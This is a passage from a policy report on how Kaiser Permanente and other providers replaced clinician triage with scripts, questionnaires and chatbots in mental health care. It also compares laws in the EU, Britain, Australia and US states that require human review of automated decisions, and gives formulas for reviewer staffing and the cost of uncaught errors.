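Faith Fischetti, a 22-year-old helpline volunteer, tried Tessa after she heard about the closure and got links unrelated to her questions. She asked why NEDA couldn't have both a chatbot, to screen people at any hour and send those in crisis to a hotline, and a helpline for everyone who wanted to talk to a person. Her plan would have shortened the waits and kept many emergencies away from untrained volunteers, but NEDA would still have had to pay the helpline staff.

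## Algorithms in place of clinicians in mental health triage

NEDA closed its helpline and promoted a chatbot. Kaiser Permanente, a Californian nonprofit that insures patients and runs the clinics that treat them, kept its mental health phone line. But it changed how it does triage by changing who answers the phone and adding an online questionnaire.

Much of what is publicly known about the new system in Northern California comes from the National Union of Healthcare Workers, which represents about 2,400 of Kaiser's mental health staff there. The union has sent regulators one complaint about the phone line, NUHW (2025), and one about the questionnaire, NUHW (2026). It was in contract talks with Kaiser when it sent the second, so it had a reason to make the changes look bad. But the complaints reproduce scripts and screenshots that readers can judge for themselves.

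### The call with a clinician

Before the change, people who phoned Kaiser about a mental health problem spoke to a triage clinician, a licensed psychologist, social worker or family therapist. According to NUHW, therapists new to the job spent four weeks observing an experienced triage clinician, who then observed them. They generally needed a year to become fully competent.

A call usually took 10 to 15 minutes. The clinician took a brief history, asked about self-harm and harm to others, and listened to the patient's tone of voice and rhythm of speech. If a parent was calling about a child, she asked about sleep, appetite and behaviour, because children at high risk rarely tell their parents that they want to hurt themselves. She made a preliminary diagnosis and could then send the patient to an emergency room, book an urgent appointment within 48 hours or a routine one within 10 working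 days, or refer the patient elsewhere, for example to addiction services.

This is a union's description of its own members' work, and it may be flattering. Kaiser's mental health care already had problems under the old system. State regulators fined it US$4 million in 2014 for long waits between therapy appointments. CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) reports that in 2023 Kaiser agreed to pay a US$50 million fine and invest US$150 million in improvements, after the state found serious delays in care.

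### Three minutes with a script

In January 2024 Kaiser began sending these calls to telephone service representatives, clerical staff who work from home and need only a high school diploma. NUHW says the typical call lasts under three minutes. The representative reads one to four scripted questions, depending on the answers, and then books an appointment or refers the patient to a programme. Patients with "mild to moderate" symptoms may go to an outside company that provides therapy online.

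If a patient reports thoughts of harming themselves or someone else, the representative must transfer the call at once to a regional centre staffed by licensed clinicians. Kaiser says its clerical staff are trained to escalate emergencies, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*. But unless the patient volunteers information, a transfer depends on how they answer the scripted questions.

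The first question for adults is whether they have had thoughts of hurting themselves or someone else "currently or in the last 5 days". One new patient phoned about a week after taking an overdose and answered no. The representative booked an ordinary first appointment more than a week away. When the patient arrived, the therapist found that she was actively suicidal and placed her on an involuntary 72-hour hold within minutes. The patient had been having thoughts of self-harm since the call.

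The union blames the five-day limit, which therapists say has no research behind it. The question also covers only thoughts, not attempts. Kaiser could fix that by adding a line to the script, which a clerk could read as well as a therapist could. The added line might have identified this patient, but it would not help with someone who answers no to both questions in a voice that would make a clinician ask again.

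### Fifteen questions online

Kaiser introduced the online questionnaire, called an E-Visit, in late 2023. Patients log in and choose "Anxiety and Depression" from a list of symptoms, where it appears just below "Acne". The opening page says that the E-Visit is only for non-urgent concerns, and tells patients to call 911 in an emergency or their local clinic if they are having thoughts of harming themselves.

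On the questionnaire, the patient then rates how often 15 problems have bothered them over the past two weeks. Eight of the questions come from the PHQ-9, the depression scale used in the Therabot trial, and seven make up the GAD-7, a similar scale for anxiety. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day").

Kaiser leaves out the last of the PHQ-9's nine questions, which asks how often the patient has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves.

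Omitting the ninth question makes little difference to most people's scores. Researchers already use an eight-question version, the PHQ-8, with the same cut-offs, often in surveys where nobody could respond to a worrying answer. Kaiser may have thought that nobody could respond to answers on an automated form either, but a triage tool is supposed to find the people who can't wait, and Kaiser has clinicians who could phone them. Without the ninth question, suicidal patients have to realise that the warning on the opening page applies to them, leave the form and make a call. Therabot also relied on users to make the call themselves, but staff read its conversations.

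In February 2025, California's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans, found that Kaiser had not shown enough oversight to ensure that patients were screened for suicide risk. NUHW cites this finding against the E-Visit, although the passage it quotes is about Kaiser's quality assurance in general.

Cut-off scores turn the total into a category. On the depression scale, mild starts at 5 points, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. On the anxiety scale, the cut-offs are 5, 10 and 15.

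Two patients can give the same answers to every depression question except the one about sleep. The first slept badly on seven of the past 14 nights and chooses "several days", for 1 point. The second slept badly on eight nights and chooses "more than half the days", for 2. If their totals are 9 and 10, one extra bad night changes the result from mild to moderate depression. A clinician would probably see no difference between them until she asked about something else, such as an earlier suicide attempt or whether they could still go to work.

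### What four test runs showed

Between April and June 2026 the union collected screenshots from four completed E-Visits, each with a different level of symptoms.

| Depression score (maximum 24) | Anxiety score (maximum 21) | What the patient was offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1, after two questions | 1, after two questions | Stress management support, self-care apps and health classes, or contacting a local clinic |
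| 7 (mild) | 7 (mild) | Online therapy with Meru Health |
| 14 (moderate) | 13 (moderate) | Online therapy with Meru Health |
| 24 (severe) | 21 (severe) | Online therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |

The patients with mild and moderate symptoms got the same referral, so the line between those categories, at scores of 9 and 10, made no difference in these tests, although the union's complaint uses it to show how arbitrary cut-offs can be. If the tool uses the depression scale alone, the referral changes somewhere between scores of 1 and 7 and again between 14 and 24, but four tests can't locate those cut-offs more precisely. One answer could still decide whether a patient is offered therapy or an app.

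Meru's 12-week programme combines videos and activities with no more than four online sessions with a licensed therapist, according to Romeo (2026), in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients*. Treating mild and moderate symptoms alike with this programme may provide enough care for someone who scores 7 but too little for someone who scores 14.

The patient with the lowest scores saw only the four questions on the first page before the tool stopped. None of them covered sleep, appetite or feelings of failure. Someone who has all three problems but plays down their low mood could get the same result. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist on the union's bargaining committee, told CalMatters that people with depression commonly minimise their symptoms.

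The patient with the highest scores answered "nearly every day" to all 15 questions. The tool offered two ways to start therapy but did not show how soon either would begin. A triage clinician could have booked this patient within 48 hours or sent them to an emergency room. The screenshots end with the referral, so someone at Kaiser might have noticed the score when the patient tried to book.

### Whether a clinician sees the answers

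The referrals appeared within seconds, so no clinician could have read the answers first. Yet according to a 2025 article on Kaiser's website, a health care professional reviews the answers to an e-visit and the patient gets a reply within four hours. The article covers e-visits for about 30 health concerns, and the one for anxiety and depression may work differently, or a clinician might read the answers after the referral. A later review would be a human check only if the clinician could change the referral and reach the patient, who might by then have downloaded an app and stopped looking for help.

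Kaiser denies that the tool uses AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or decide what care is medically necessary. This may well be true, because adding up 15 answers doesn't require AI, and neither did the Arkansas formula. But the union objects to any software choosing a patient's level of care, which it says California law forbids. Kaiser also says that licensed professionals still make the clinical decisions. The dispute depends partly on whether telling someone to start online therapy or try a self-care app is a clinical decision. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told Romeo that a licensed professional must decide what level of care a patient needs.

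Kaiser defended the tool more fully in *San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands*, from Becker's Behavioral Health. It said that therapists and union representatives had contributed to the tool's design, that the E-Visit is "an additional path to getting care — not the only path", and that every screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person. The phone number matters because it gives patients who distrust the form a way out of it. But if it leads to the main mental health line, they will reach a representative working from a script.

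### How many patients the system gets wrong

Harimandir Khalsa joined a triage team of nine at Kaiser's Walnut Creek clinic just over three years ago, and three are left. Michigan Public's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026) also reports her figures. They cover only one clinic, and Kaiser also has licensed clinicians at its regional triage centre, so its total triage staff may have fallen by less. The reports don't specify whether the other six lost their jobs or moved to other work.

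Where the clinicians went matters because Kaiser blames much of its past trouble on a shortage of care providers. Giving 1,000 callers 10 to 15 minutes each takes between 167 and 250 hours of a clinician's time. Patients would benefit if Kaiser used those hours for therapy, but if it cut the payroll instead, they lost the clinicians' check and got nothing in return. Marcucci-Morris told San Francisco officials that the changes were about "saving a buck". Kaiser says it has invested more than US$2 billion since 2020 in expanding its mental health facilities and networks, and that it now consistently meets the state's rules on timely care.

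Khalsa takes almost two dozen triage calls a day. She told Romeo that on a typical day up to a third come from people who have struggled to get suitable care. She has seen delays of weeks, and cases where the new system missed self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt. Marcucci-Morris usually meets patients about two weeks after triage and says their symptoms are much more serious than they used to be. Melissa Stevens, a Kaiser psychologist who works with chronic pain patients, says some people she referred for severe depression or delusions were put in group classes or never contacted until she intervened by phone.

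These accounts are consistent with one another, but they are not a representative sample. Patients the system sent to the right place have little reason to call Khalsa to complain. Capital & Main, which published Romeo's article, discloses that the union helps fund the outlet. The accounts show that serious errors happen, as the case of the patient who had taken an overdose makes clear, but not how common the errors are or whether the old triage teams made fewer.

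In February 2026 Kaiser agreed to pay more than US$28 million to patients who had gone outside its network for mental health care between 2021 and 2024. The US Department of Labor said Kaiser had used answers to questionnaires "to improperly prevent patients from receiving care". Kaiser said the matter did not involve AI. Most of that period came before the E-Visit, so the settlement doesn't prove anything about the current tool.

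Kaiser could measure the error rate from its own records by counting how many patients with routine bookings needed emergency care before or at their first appointment, and comparing the figures for 2023 and 2025. It would have to phone a random sample of the people sent to apps and classes, because they may never see a clinician. At present, the therapist often discovers a triage error at the first appointment, about two weeks late.

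### The contract dispute

The Northern California contract expired on 30 September 2025. The union wants a new one to state that AI "is not to replace but to assist" staff. Kaiser accepted similar wording in Southern California but has refused it in the north. According to NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026), Kaiser also wants to be able to lay off clinicians while sending more patients to outside companies, and wants "sole discretion" over how it organises mental health care.

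Kaiser has offered a pay rise of 17.5% over the life of the contract and a joint committee on AI that would include clinicians and union representatives. *Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation* (Sims and Smith, 2026), a message to staff from Kaiser's personnel chiefs, said the union had turned the committee down. Their second message, *NUHW bargaining next steps* (Sims and Smith, 2026), said in August that the offer still stood. Kaiser modelled it on an agreement with another group of its unions, which MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* calls a landmark.

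Neither proposal would guarantee a human check. The committee would give "input and recommendations", so its members could point out that the questionnaire lacks a question about suicide but couldn't make Kaiser add one. The union's sentence about assisting staff sets no minimum number of clinicians, so Kaiser could sign it and still let a triage team shrink from nine to three by not replacing people who leave.

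The therapists held a one-day strike in March 2026, and about 23,000 Kaiser nurses walked out in sympathy, according to KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*. Four days of mediation in August ended without a deal. On 1 September San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to ask Kaiser to withdraw its demands on AI, outsourcing and clinical authority. Kaiser had sent a letter but declined to attend the board's hearing in July. The city and other local public employers paid Kaiser US$508 million in premiums last year, which gives them some influence with the company.

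KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health care* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides still had no contract and no further mediation dates, and that the union had authorised a three-day strike but not scheduled it. The Department of Managed Health Care confirmed in July that it was investigating the complaint about the questionnaire, the first it had received from a union about a health plan's alleged use of algorithms and AI in mental health care. The department keeps the details of such investigations confidential.

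### A chatbot that hands over to a clinician

England's health service also uses software at this stage, but for a narrower task. NHS Talking Therapies treats anxiety and depression, and people can refer themselves without seeing a doctor. Some local services have put a chatbot called Limbic Access on their websites. Patients use it to describe their problem and complete standard questionnaires, and it sends their answers to the service. A member of staff then assesses the patient and decides on treatment. Kaiser's E-Visit appears to both collect the answers and choose the referral.

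Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency Within Psychotherapy Services*, studied 64,862 patients at nine services. With the chatbot, clinicians spent less time on each assessment, and patients waited less, dropped out less often and recovered more often. The researchers thought this was mainly because clinicians had useful information before they spoke to the patient.

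Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot*, studied 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 15% at services that adopted the chatbot and by 6% at comparable services that didn't. Among people from ethnic minorities they rose by 29%. Patients' comments suggested that some found it easier to begin without another person involved. This supports Kaiser's argument that an online form can be a useful extra way to seek treatment.

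Employees of Limbic, the company that sells the chatbot, led both studies. Neither was a randomised trial, so services that chose to adopt the chatbot may have been improving for other reasons. The studies also did not test a version without the staff assessment, so the better recovery rates are no evidence that a service could safely drop the assessment.

A successful chatbot also creates work for the staff who assess the patients it refers. A service that used to receive 100 referrals a month would get 115 with the chatbot, compared with an expected 106 without it. With the same staff, each patient would then get about 8% less assessment time. The time the chatbot saves may make up for this, but not if managers use the same saving to justify employing fewer assessors.

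Limbic's technology is now also used in the United States, where staff are less happy with it. Rogers Behavioral Health, a Wisconsin-based provider, announced a partnership with the company in late 2024 and uses its AI for intake. Erin Quinlan, who works at a Rogers clinic in Madison, told Romeo that a patient at severe risk of suicide who needed a hospital bed was instead admitted to the lowest level of care in her building. She estimates that her group classes, usually of at least eight people, typically include at least one person who shouldn't be there. Kate Zolandz, a former Rogers therapist, noticed that screening for past aggression seemed to be missing after the change.

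Rogers staff voted 54 to 4 in April 2026 to join the union that is fighting Kaiser. They have no figures from before the chatbot for comparison. Rogers says that only its licensed clinicians decide on admission, placement and treatment. The staff's account and Rogers's could both be true if clinicians approve each placement using the information the software gathered, but don't have enough time with the patient to find out what is missing.

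## What the law requires of the human check

Whether it is legal for a clinician at Rogers to approve a placement without time to find out what the software missed depends on what the law requires of the person approving. Many laws require only that a person take part in the decision. Some require that person to hold a licence or a civil service post, and a few require training and authority. Others let software decide but give the person affected the right to reach a human afterwards.

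### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing or cutting a benefit would be such a decision. An agency that lets software issue one alone breaches the article unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed, or a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

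A welfare agency would usually need a law authorising it to make fully automated decisions. Germany's social security code allows them if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. But software can detect only the reasons its designers thought of, so it may treat a family whose payslip was lost in the post like any other family without one.

Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency could be tempted to add a human signature and change nothing else. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". They said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Cigna's doctors, who decided claims in 1.2 seconds without the patient's records, would fail that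 test.

The leading court ruling concerns a German lender that refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that if only the lender's step counted, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

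The ruling makes token review riskier for welfare agencies too. If caseworkers almost always follow a risk score, the score may count as the decision even though a person signs each letter. But the court did not specify how closely caseworkers must follow the score for this to apply, and a high rate of agreement could also mean that the score is usually right. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered the same problem later that month, in a case about software that sorted jobseekers by their chance of finding work. Counsellors made the final decision, but the court held that this alone didn't settle whether the software's output counted as the decision, and it sent the case back to a lower court.

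Uber accused drivers of fraud and cut them off from its app. It said staff had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court was not persuaded that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. Regulators can also fine organisations over automated decisions, as Hamburg's data protection authority did in 2025 when it fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to properly explain automated credit card refusals.

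The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal is part of a wider package on data law. Member states were due to vote on the package on 29 June 2026 but postponed the vote because they disagreed about the package's content, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Britain and Australia

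Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since reversed the default on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can generally let software make a significant decision alone if it tells people about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human intervention if they ask. These rules took effect in February 2026. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, including much of the work on disability benefits.

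The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a token review doesn't exempt it from the rules. Falling under the rules matters less than it does in the EU, because the agency then only has to provide the safeguards. An agency is most likely to breach the law by failing to tell people about the decision or by giving them no way to reach someone who can change it.

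If HMRC ran the first version of its Child Benefit scheme today, it could argue that its staff were meaningfully involved because they made every suspension. If it lost that argument, it would have to offer the safeguards, but parents might only be able to use them after their money had stopped. The Act would not require anyone to check the payroll before stopping the payments.

Australia still has no general rule on automated government decisions. The government consulted the public on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025 and was still planning one in September 2026. Australia's social security law lets the head of the responsible department arrange for a computer to make decisions, and treats them as the department head's own. An automated refusal therefore doesn't in itself break the law. Robodebt was unlawful because it relied on averaging, not because it was automated. New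 Zealand's 2026 law also permits automated benefit decisions, subject to "appropriate safeguards".

A narrower Australian change takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make with people's personal information. They must include decisions that a person finishes after a program has done a substantial part of the work, so an agency can't avoid disclosure by adding a token review. But few people read privacy policies, and the change doesn't give people a right to talk to a human about a decision.

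### Public employees and food stamps

The American food aid programme has a stricter rule about who decides eligibility. States must use public employees hired on merit to interview applicants, decide whether they qualify and for how much, and make changes that may affect their benefits. Contractors can screen applications, help people apply and collect documents. The Food and Nutrition Service, which runs the programme for the Agriculture Department, has seen "systemic failures" when states used private contractors for parts of the eligibility work.

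A state would breach the rule by letting a contractor refuse an application, and probably by letting software refuse one on its own. A token review could satisfy the rule, because it specifies who must decide but not what they must look at or for how long. In Indiana, state employees kept the final decision throughout the IBM contract.

The requirement is still law, but the federal government is moving to relax it. In March 2025 its personnel office advised that states could choose how to staff their programmes unless another law required a particular method, as the food aid law does. According to the Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026), a memo to states dated 14 May, the service is still reviewing how the advice and the food aid law fit together. Meanwhile, it has invited states to propose trials in which staff hired outside the merit system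 make these decisions.

Congress may go further. A clause in the House farm bill would let states hire private contractors to decide eligibility, according to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group that opposes the change. The clause would forbid states from explicitly rewarding contractors for delays or refusals. This ban might not prevent hasty refusals like Indiana's, which came from pressure to appear timely.

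FRAC accepts that agencies are short of staff but blames low funding, not the merit rule. A state could use contractors to reduce caseloads, which might give workers more time for each file, but it could just as easily use them to replace experienced staff.

On 6 December 2026, House and Senate negotiators unveiled a compromise farm bill, which has not yet become law. *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026) reports that the bill would delay until fiscal 2030 a requirement for states to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits. This early report doesn't mention the contractor clause.

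### Licensed clinicians

Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI, algorithms or other software refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Software may not replace a clinician's decision. A licensed physician or another professional competent in the clinical issue must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

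An insurer breaches this law if its software issues the refusal, or if the reviewer never considers the patient's history. Cigna's reviews would probably have failed for lack of records. An insurer can't avoid the law by arguing that its program isn't AI. But the law sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could have a doctor open each record for a few seconds and claim to have complied.

The law applies when an insurer reviews care that a provider has requested, and mental health triage usually happens before that. A separate California rule on phone triage lets unlicensed staff ask questions on a clinician's behalf, but they can't use the answers to assess callers or decide when callers need to be seen. A script that leads straight to a booking would breach this rule if choosing the booking counts as assessing the caller. The state regulator is investigating the union's complaint about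 Kaiser's online questionnaire.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with *Public Act 104-0054*, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Those professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing, notes and organising referrals, but they remain fully responsible for what it produces. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions or mental states. If a session is recorded or transcribed, they must get the client's written consent before using AI to help with the records.

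A therapy chatbot would breach the Act even if a therapist read every conversation, because the chatbot itself would be communicating with the client. Checks like those in the Therabot trial would not make a similar public service legal in Illinois.

The Act is weaker on treatment plans. AI may draft one if the licensed professional reviews and approves it, but the Act sets no standard for the review. A therapist who glanced at a plan and clicked "approve" might satisfy the wording. The Act's definition of licensed professionals also excludes physicians, so its list of forbidden uses doesn't apply to psychiatrists.

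Other states' laws range from a near copy of the Illinois Act to rules that cover only advertising. The table draws on *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide from an app maker.

| State | Main rule | In force | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type | May 2025 | US$2,500 |
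| Nevada | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or program it specifically to provide mental health care | July 2025 | US$15,000 |
| Illinois | A licensed professional must conduct therapy | August 2025 | US$10,000 |
| Rhode Island | Much the same as Illinois | June 2026 | No dollar amount |
| Tennessee | Companies may not advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | July 2026 | US$5,000 |

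*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine and Vermont, whose law requires a professional to review a chatbot's advice in advance. It leaves out Utah, which regulates the chatbots without banning them.

Tennessee's law covers only what companies claim about their AI, so having a human reviewer doesn't change a company's duties there. Utah doesn't require a reviewer either, but a company there can gain a defence against some legal claims by filing a safety policy with the state. That policy might include human monitoring.

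The Illinois department that licenses therapists can investigate suspected violations and impose fines after a hearing (IDFPR, 2025). It does not appear to have announced a fine under the Act so far. State attorneys general also use older consumer protection and licensing laws against AI products, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Texas's attorney general, for example, began investigating in August 2025 whether Meta and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

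### Training and authority under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring real oversight capacity. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

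High-risk systems include AI that prioritises patients in emergency care and AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, or to cut or reclaim them. A welfare office would breach Article 26 if it gave oversight to temporary staff who didn't know how the system could fail, or to trained staff who weren't allowed to overrule it. A token review would therefore usually not satisfy the Act.

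Australia's aged-care assessors can't change a funding level, so they would lack the authority the Act requires. But the Act might not cover their algorithm, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. That definition would probably also exclude Robodebt's averaging, the Arkansas formula and Michigan's logic trees.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates that regulation to 8 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the duties now apply to welfare and emergency triage systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many of their existing systems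 comply.

The delay came partly because Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies could follow to show they comply. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the amendments in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* as mainly changing deadlines and supervisors' powers. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels has only given itself more time.

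Once the duties apply, breaching Article 26 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Each member state can decide whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a welfare agency might face a much smaller fine or none.

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. He vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding software and limited a legal defence based on a clinician's failure to override a wrong output.

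Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that Newsom objected to having the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards. His worry is reasonable, though legislators could have given the job to a medical board. A facility now has to preserve a clinician's judgement, but a clinician who fears losing her job for using it has less protection than the vetoed bill would have given her. Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026) reports that Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said there was still work to do to "demand human oversight".

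### Reaching a person

When a company in the EU relies on a contract or on consent to automate a decision, Article 22 of the GDPR gives the person affected a right to human intervention. Britain's new rules offer the same right more widely. The right helps only if a reviewer is available and the person affected knows about it and asks in time. In Michigan, claimants appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings that the state later counted, so a right to ask for a reviewer would probably have left most of the false findings in place.

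People in crisis who are talking to a chatbot may need someone much sooner. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing conversations with users (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Moen writes that the laws require a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services.

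A company without a protocol would break the law, but one that only shows users the number for the 988 crisis line can probably comply without employing anyone to answer an alert.

### Who gains from a ban on AI therapy

A ban is easier to enforce than a duty to supervise, because an inspector can find out whether a chatbot talked to a client but would struggle to show that a therapist didn't read a transcript carefully. A ban also stops a clinic from replacing licensed therapists with software. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) presents the state's law as a way to protect providers' jobs as well as patients.

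The Illinois Act does less for staff without a licence. It exempts peer support given by people who have had the same problems, which probably describes much of what NEDA's helpline volunteers did. A charity in Illinois could close such a helpline and offer a self-help chatbot instead, as long as it didn't claim the chatbot was therapy.

Bans can also take chatbots away from people who had no therapist. The Illinois Act applies equally to a chatbot that replaces a therapist and one that would help someone on a waiting list. After the ban, Slingshot AI stopped offering Ash in the state and showed people who tried to download it a message complaining that the law left general chatbots unregulated.

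The problem is real, though the company has an obvious interest in raising it. *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that people increasingly turn to chatbots for mental health advice, and many of those chatbots don't claim to be therapists. A ban may push some people from a product with clinicians on hand to a general assistant that nobody monitors. Nobody knows how many people have switched, but researchers could find out by comparing states that introduced bans at different times.

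California's legislators tried a different rule in SB 903. Software could have scored a mental health questionnaire, but a licensed professional would have had to interpret the result. The office of Senator Padilla, who wrote the bill, described the aim as letting AI be a professional's tool but not "the professional itself". The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the union fighting Kaiser among the bill's sponsors and records the board as neutral.

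ATA Action (2026), a telehealth lobby group, complained that an earlier version of the bill seemed to ban AI from triage in one clause and allow it in another. The California Hospital Association and its allies argued that screening tools help direct patients to the right care and support clinicians without replacing them. England's experience with Limbic gives that argument some support, but staff there assess every patient afterwards, which is close to what the bill would have required.

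The final bill passed the state Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*). Newsom vetoed it too, partly because it required professionals to approve routine screening decisions directly. A large provider would have had to pay clinicians to look at every questionnaire. The cost was a fair objection, but without such a rule a provider can save that money by dropping the human check.

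Utah's approach avoids cutting people off, but it relies on users to look after themselves once they know they are talking to AI. A stricter version could allow chatbots for people without a therapist and require the company to keep trained staff on call. It would also need to forbid clinics from using the chatbot to reduce the care they already provide. States may face federal resistance to new rules, since President Trump has warned them not to regulate AI. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that they are increasingly doing so anyway.

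### Complying with fewer staff

Suppose a welfare office has 20 trained caseworkers who check an AI system's recommendations, and it lays off 10 of them. The other 10 are still competent and have the authority to disagree, but each has twice as many cases. A public employee still makes every decision, so an American food aid office would meet the merit rule. The same arrangement would also satisfy Michigan's 2017 law, which requires staff to make fraud determinations.

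Under the GDPR, someone would have to show that the reviews had become too hurried to be meaningful. Few claimants could do that from a refusal letter. They would need the office's records of how long staff spent on each case and how often they changed the result.

The AI Act's requirement for "necessary support" could help, because a court might decide that support includes enough time. No court has had to decide this, because the duty doesn't apply yet. The Act will also require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before first using it. They will have to describe how people will oversee the system, send the results to a regulator, and update the description when it is out of date.

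An office that halved its reviewers might therefore have to update its assessment. If the office had originally promised 20 reviewers and 15 minutes per case, a regulator could see at once what had changed. But the Act doesn't require either number, and an office that had promised only "review by trained staff" could lay off half of them without changing the assessment's wording.

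## How many reviewers are needed and how to fund them

An office that wants to promise a definite number of reviewers can work it out from four figures:

Reviewers needed = cases × review share × hours per review ÷ working hours per reviewer

At its height, Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week, a rate of 1.04 million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that someone spends half an hour examining every case, and that a reviewer has 1,500 working hours a year after holidays, sickness and training. The department would have needed about 347 reviewers at that rate, compared with about seven for the 20,000 files a year it used to investigate. The department told Glenn that it expected to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17, which would have taken 261 reviewers.

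The time per case matters just as much. If a disputed debt takes two hours because someone has to phone an old employer, the number of reviewers needed rises from 347 to 1,387. Better software can also reduce the time. The nonprofit Code for America estimated that caseworkers in Minnesota averaged 70 minutes per Medicaid renewal. Automated notices and other changes cut this to 11 minutes, according to StateScoop's *States are racing to update their ‘ex parte’ Medicaid systems*. For 100,000 renewals a year, that reduces the number of caseworkers needed from 78 to 12. An agency should find out how much of the 70 minutes was spent on paperwork and how much on checking before it decides that it can do without the other 66 caseworkers.

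### What an uncaught error has to cost

A second formula estimates how many errors get past the reviewers:

Uncaught errors = N × e × (1 − s × d)

N is the number of cases, e is the share the system gets wrong, s is the review share, and d is the chance that a reviewer who examines a wrong decision corrects it.

Suppose a system decides 100,000 cases a year and gets 5% of them, or 5,000, wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of the errors in the cases they examine. If they examine every case, 2,000 errors remain. If the agency cuts review to one-fifth of cases, 4,400 remain.

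The cut eliminates 80,000 reviews. At half an hour each and US$60 an hour, the agency saves US$2.4 million and lets through 2,400 more errors, so it saves US$1,000 for each extra error. If an uncaught error costs more than that on average, the cut loses money overall. This threshold is the price of one review, US$30, divided by the 3% chance that the review corrects an error, so it doesn't depend on the number of cases or the size of the cut.

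Many wrongful refusals probably cost more than US$1,000. *Loss of Medicaid Coverage During the Renewal Process* notes that half of the people who left Medicaid in the past had no other insurance that researchers could identify. It also notes that losing coverage makes it harder to get care and raises the risk of medical debt.

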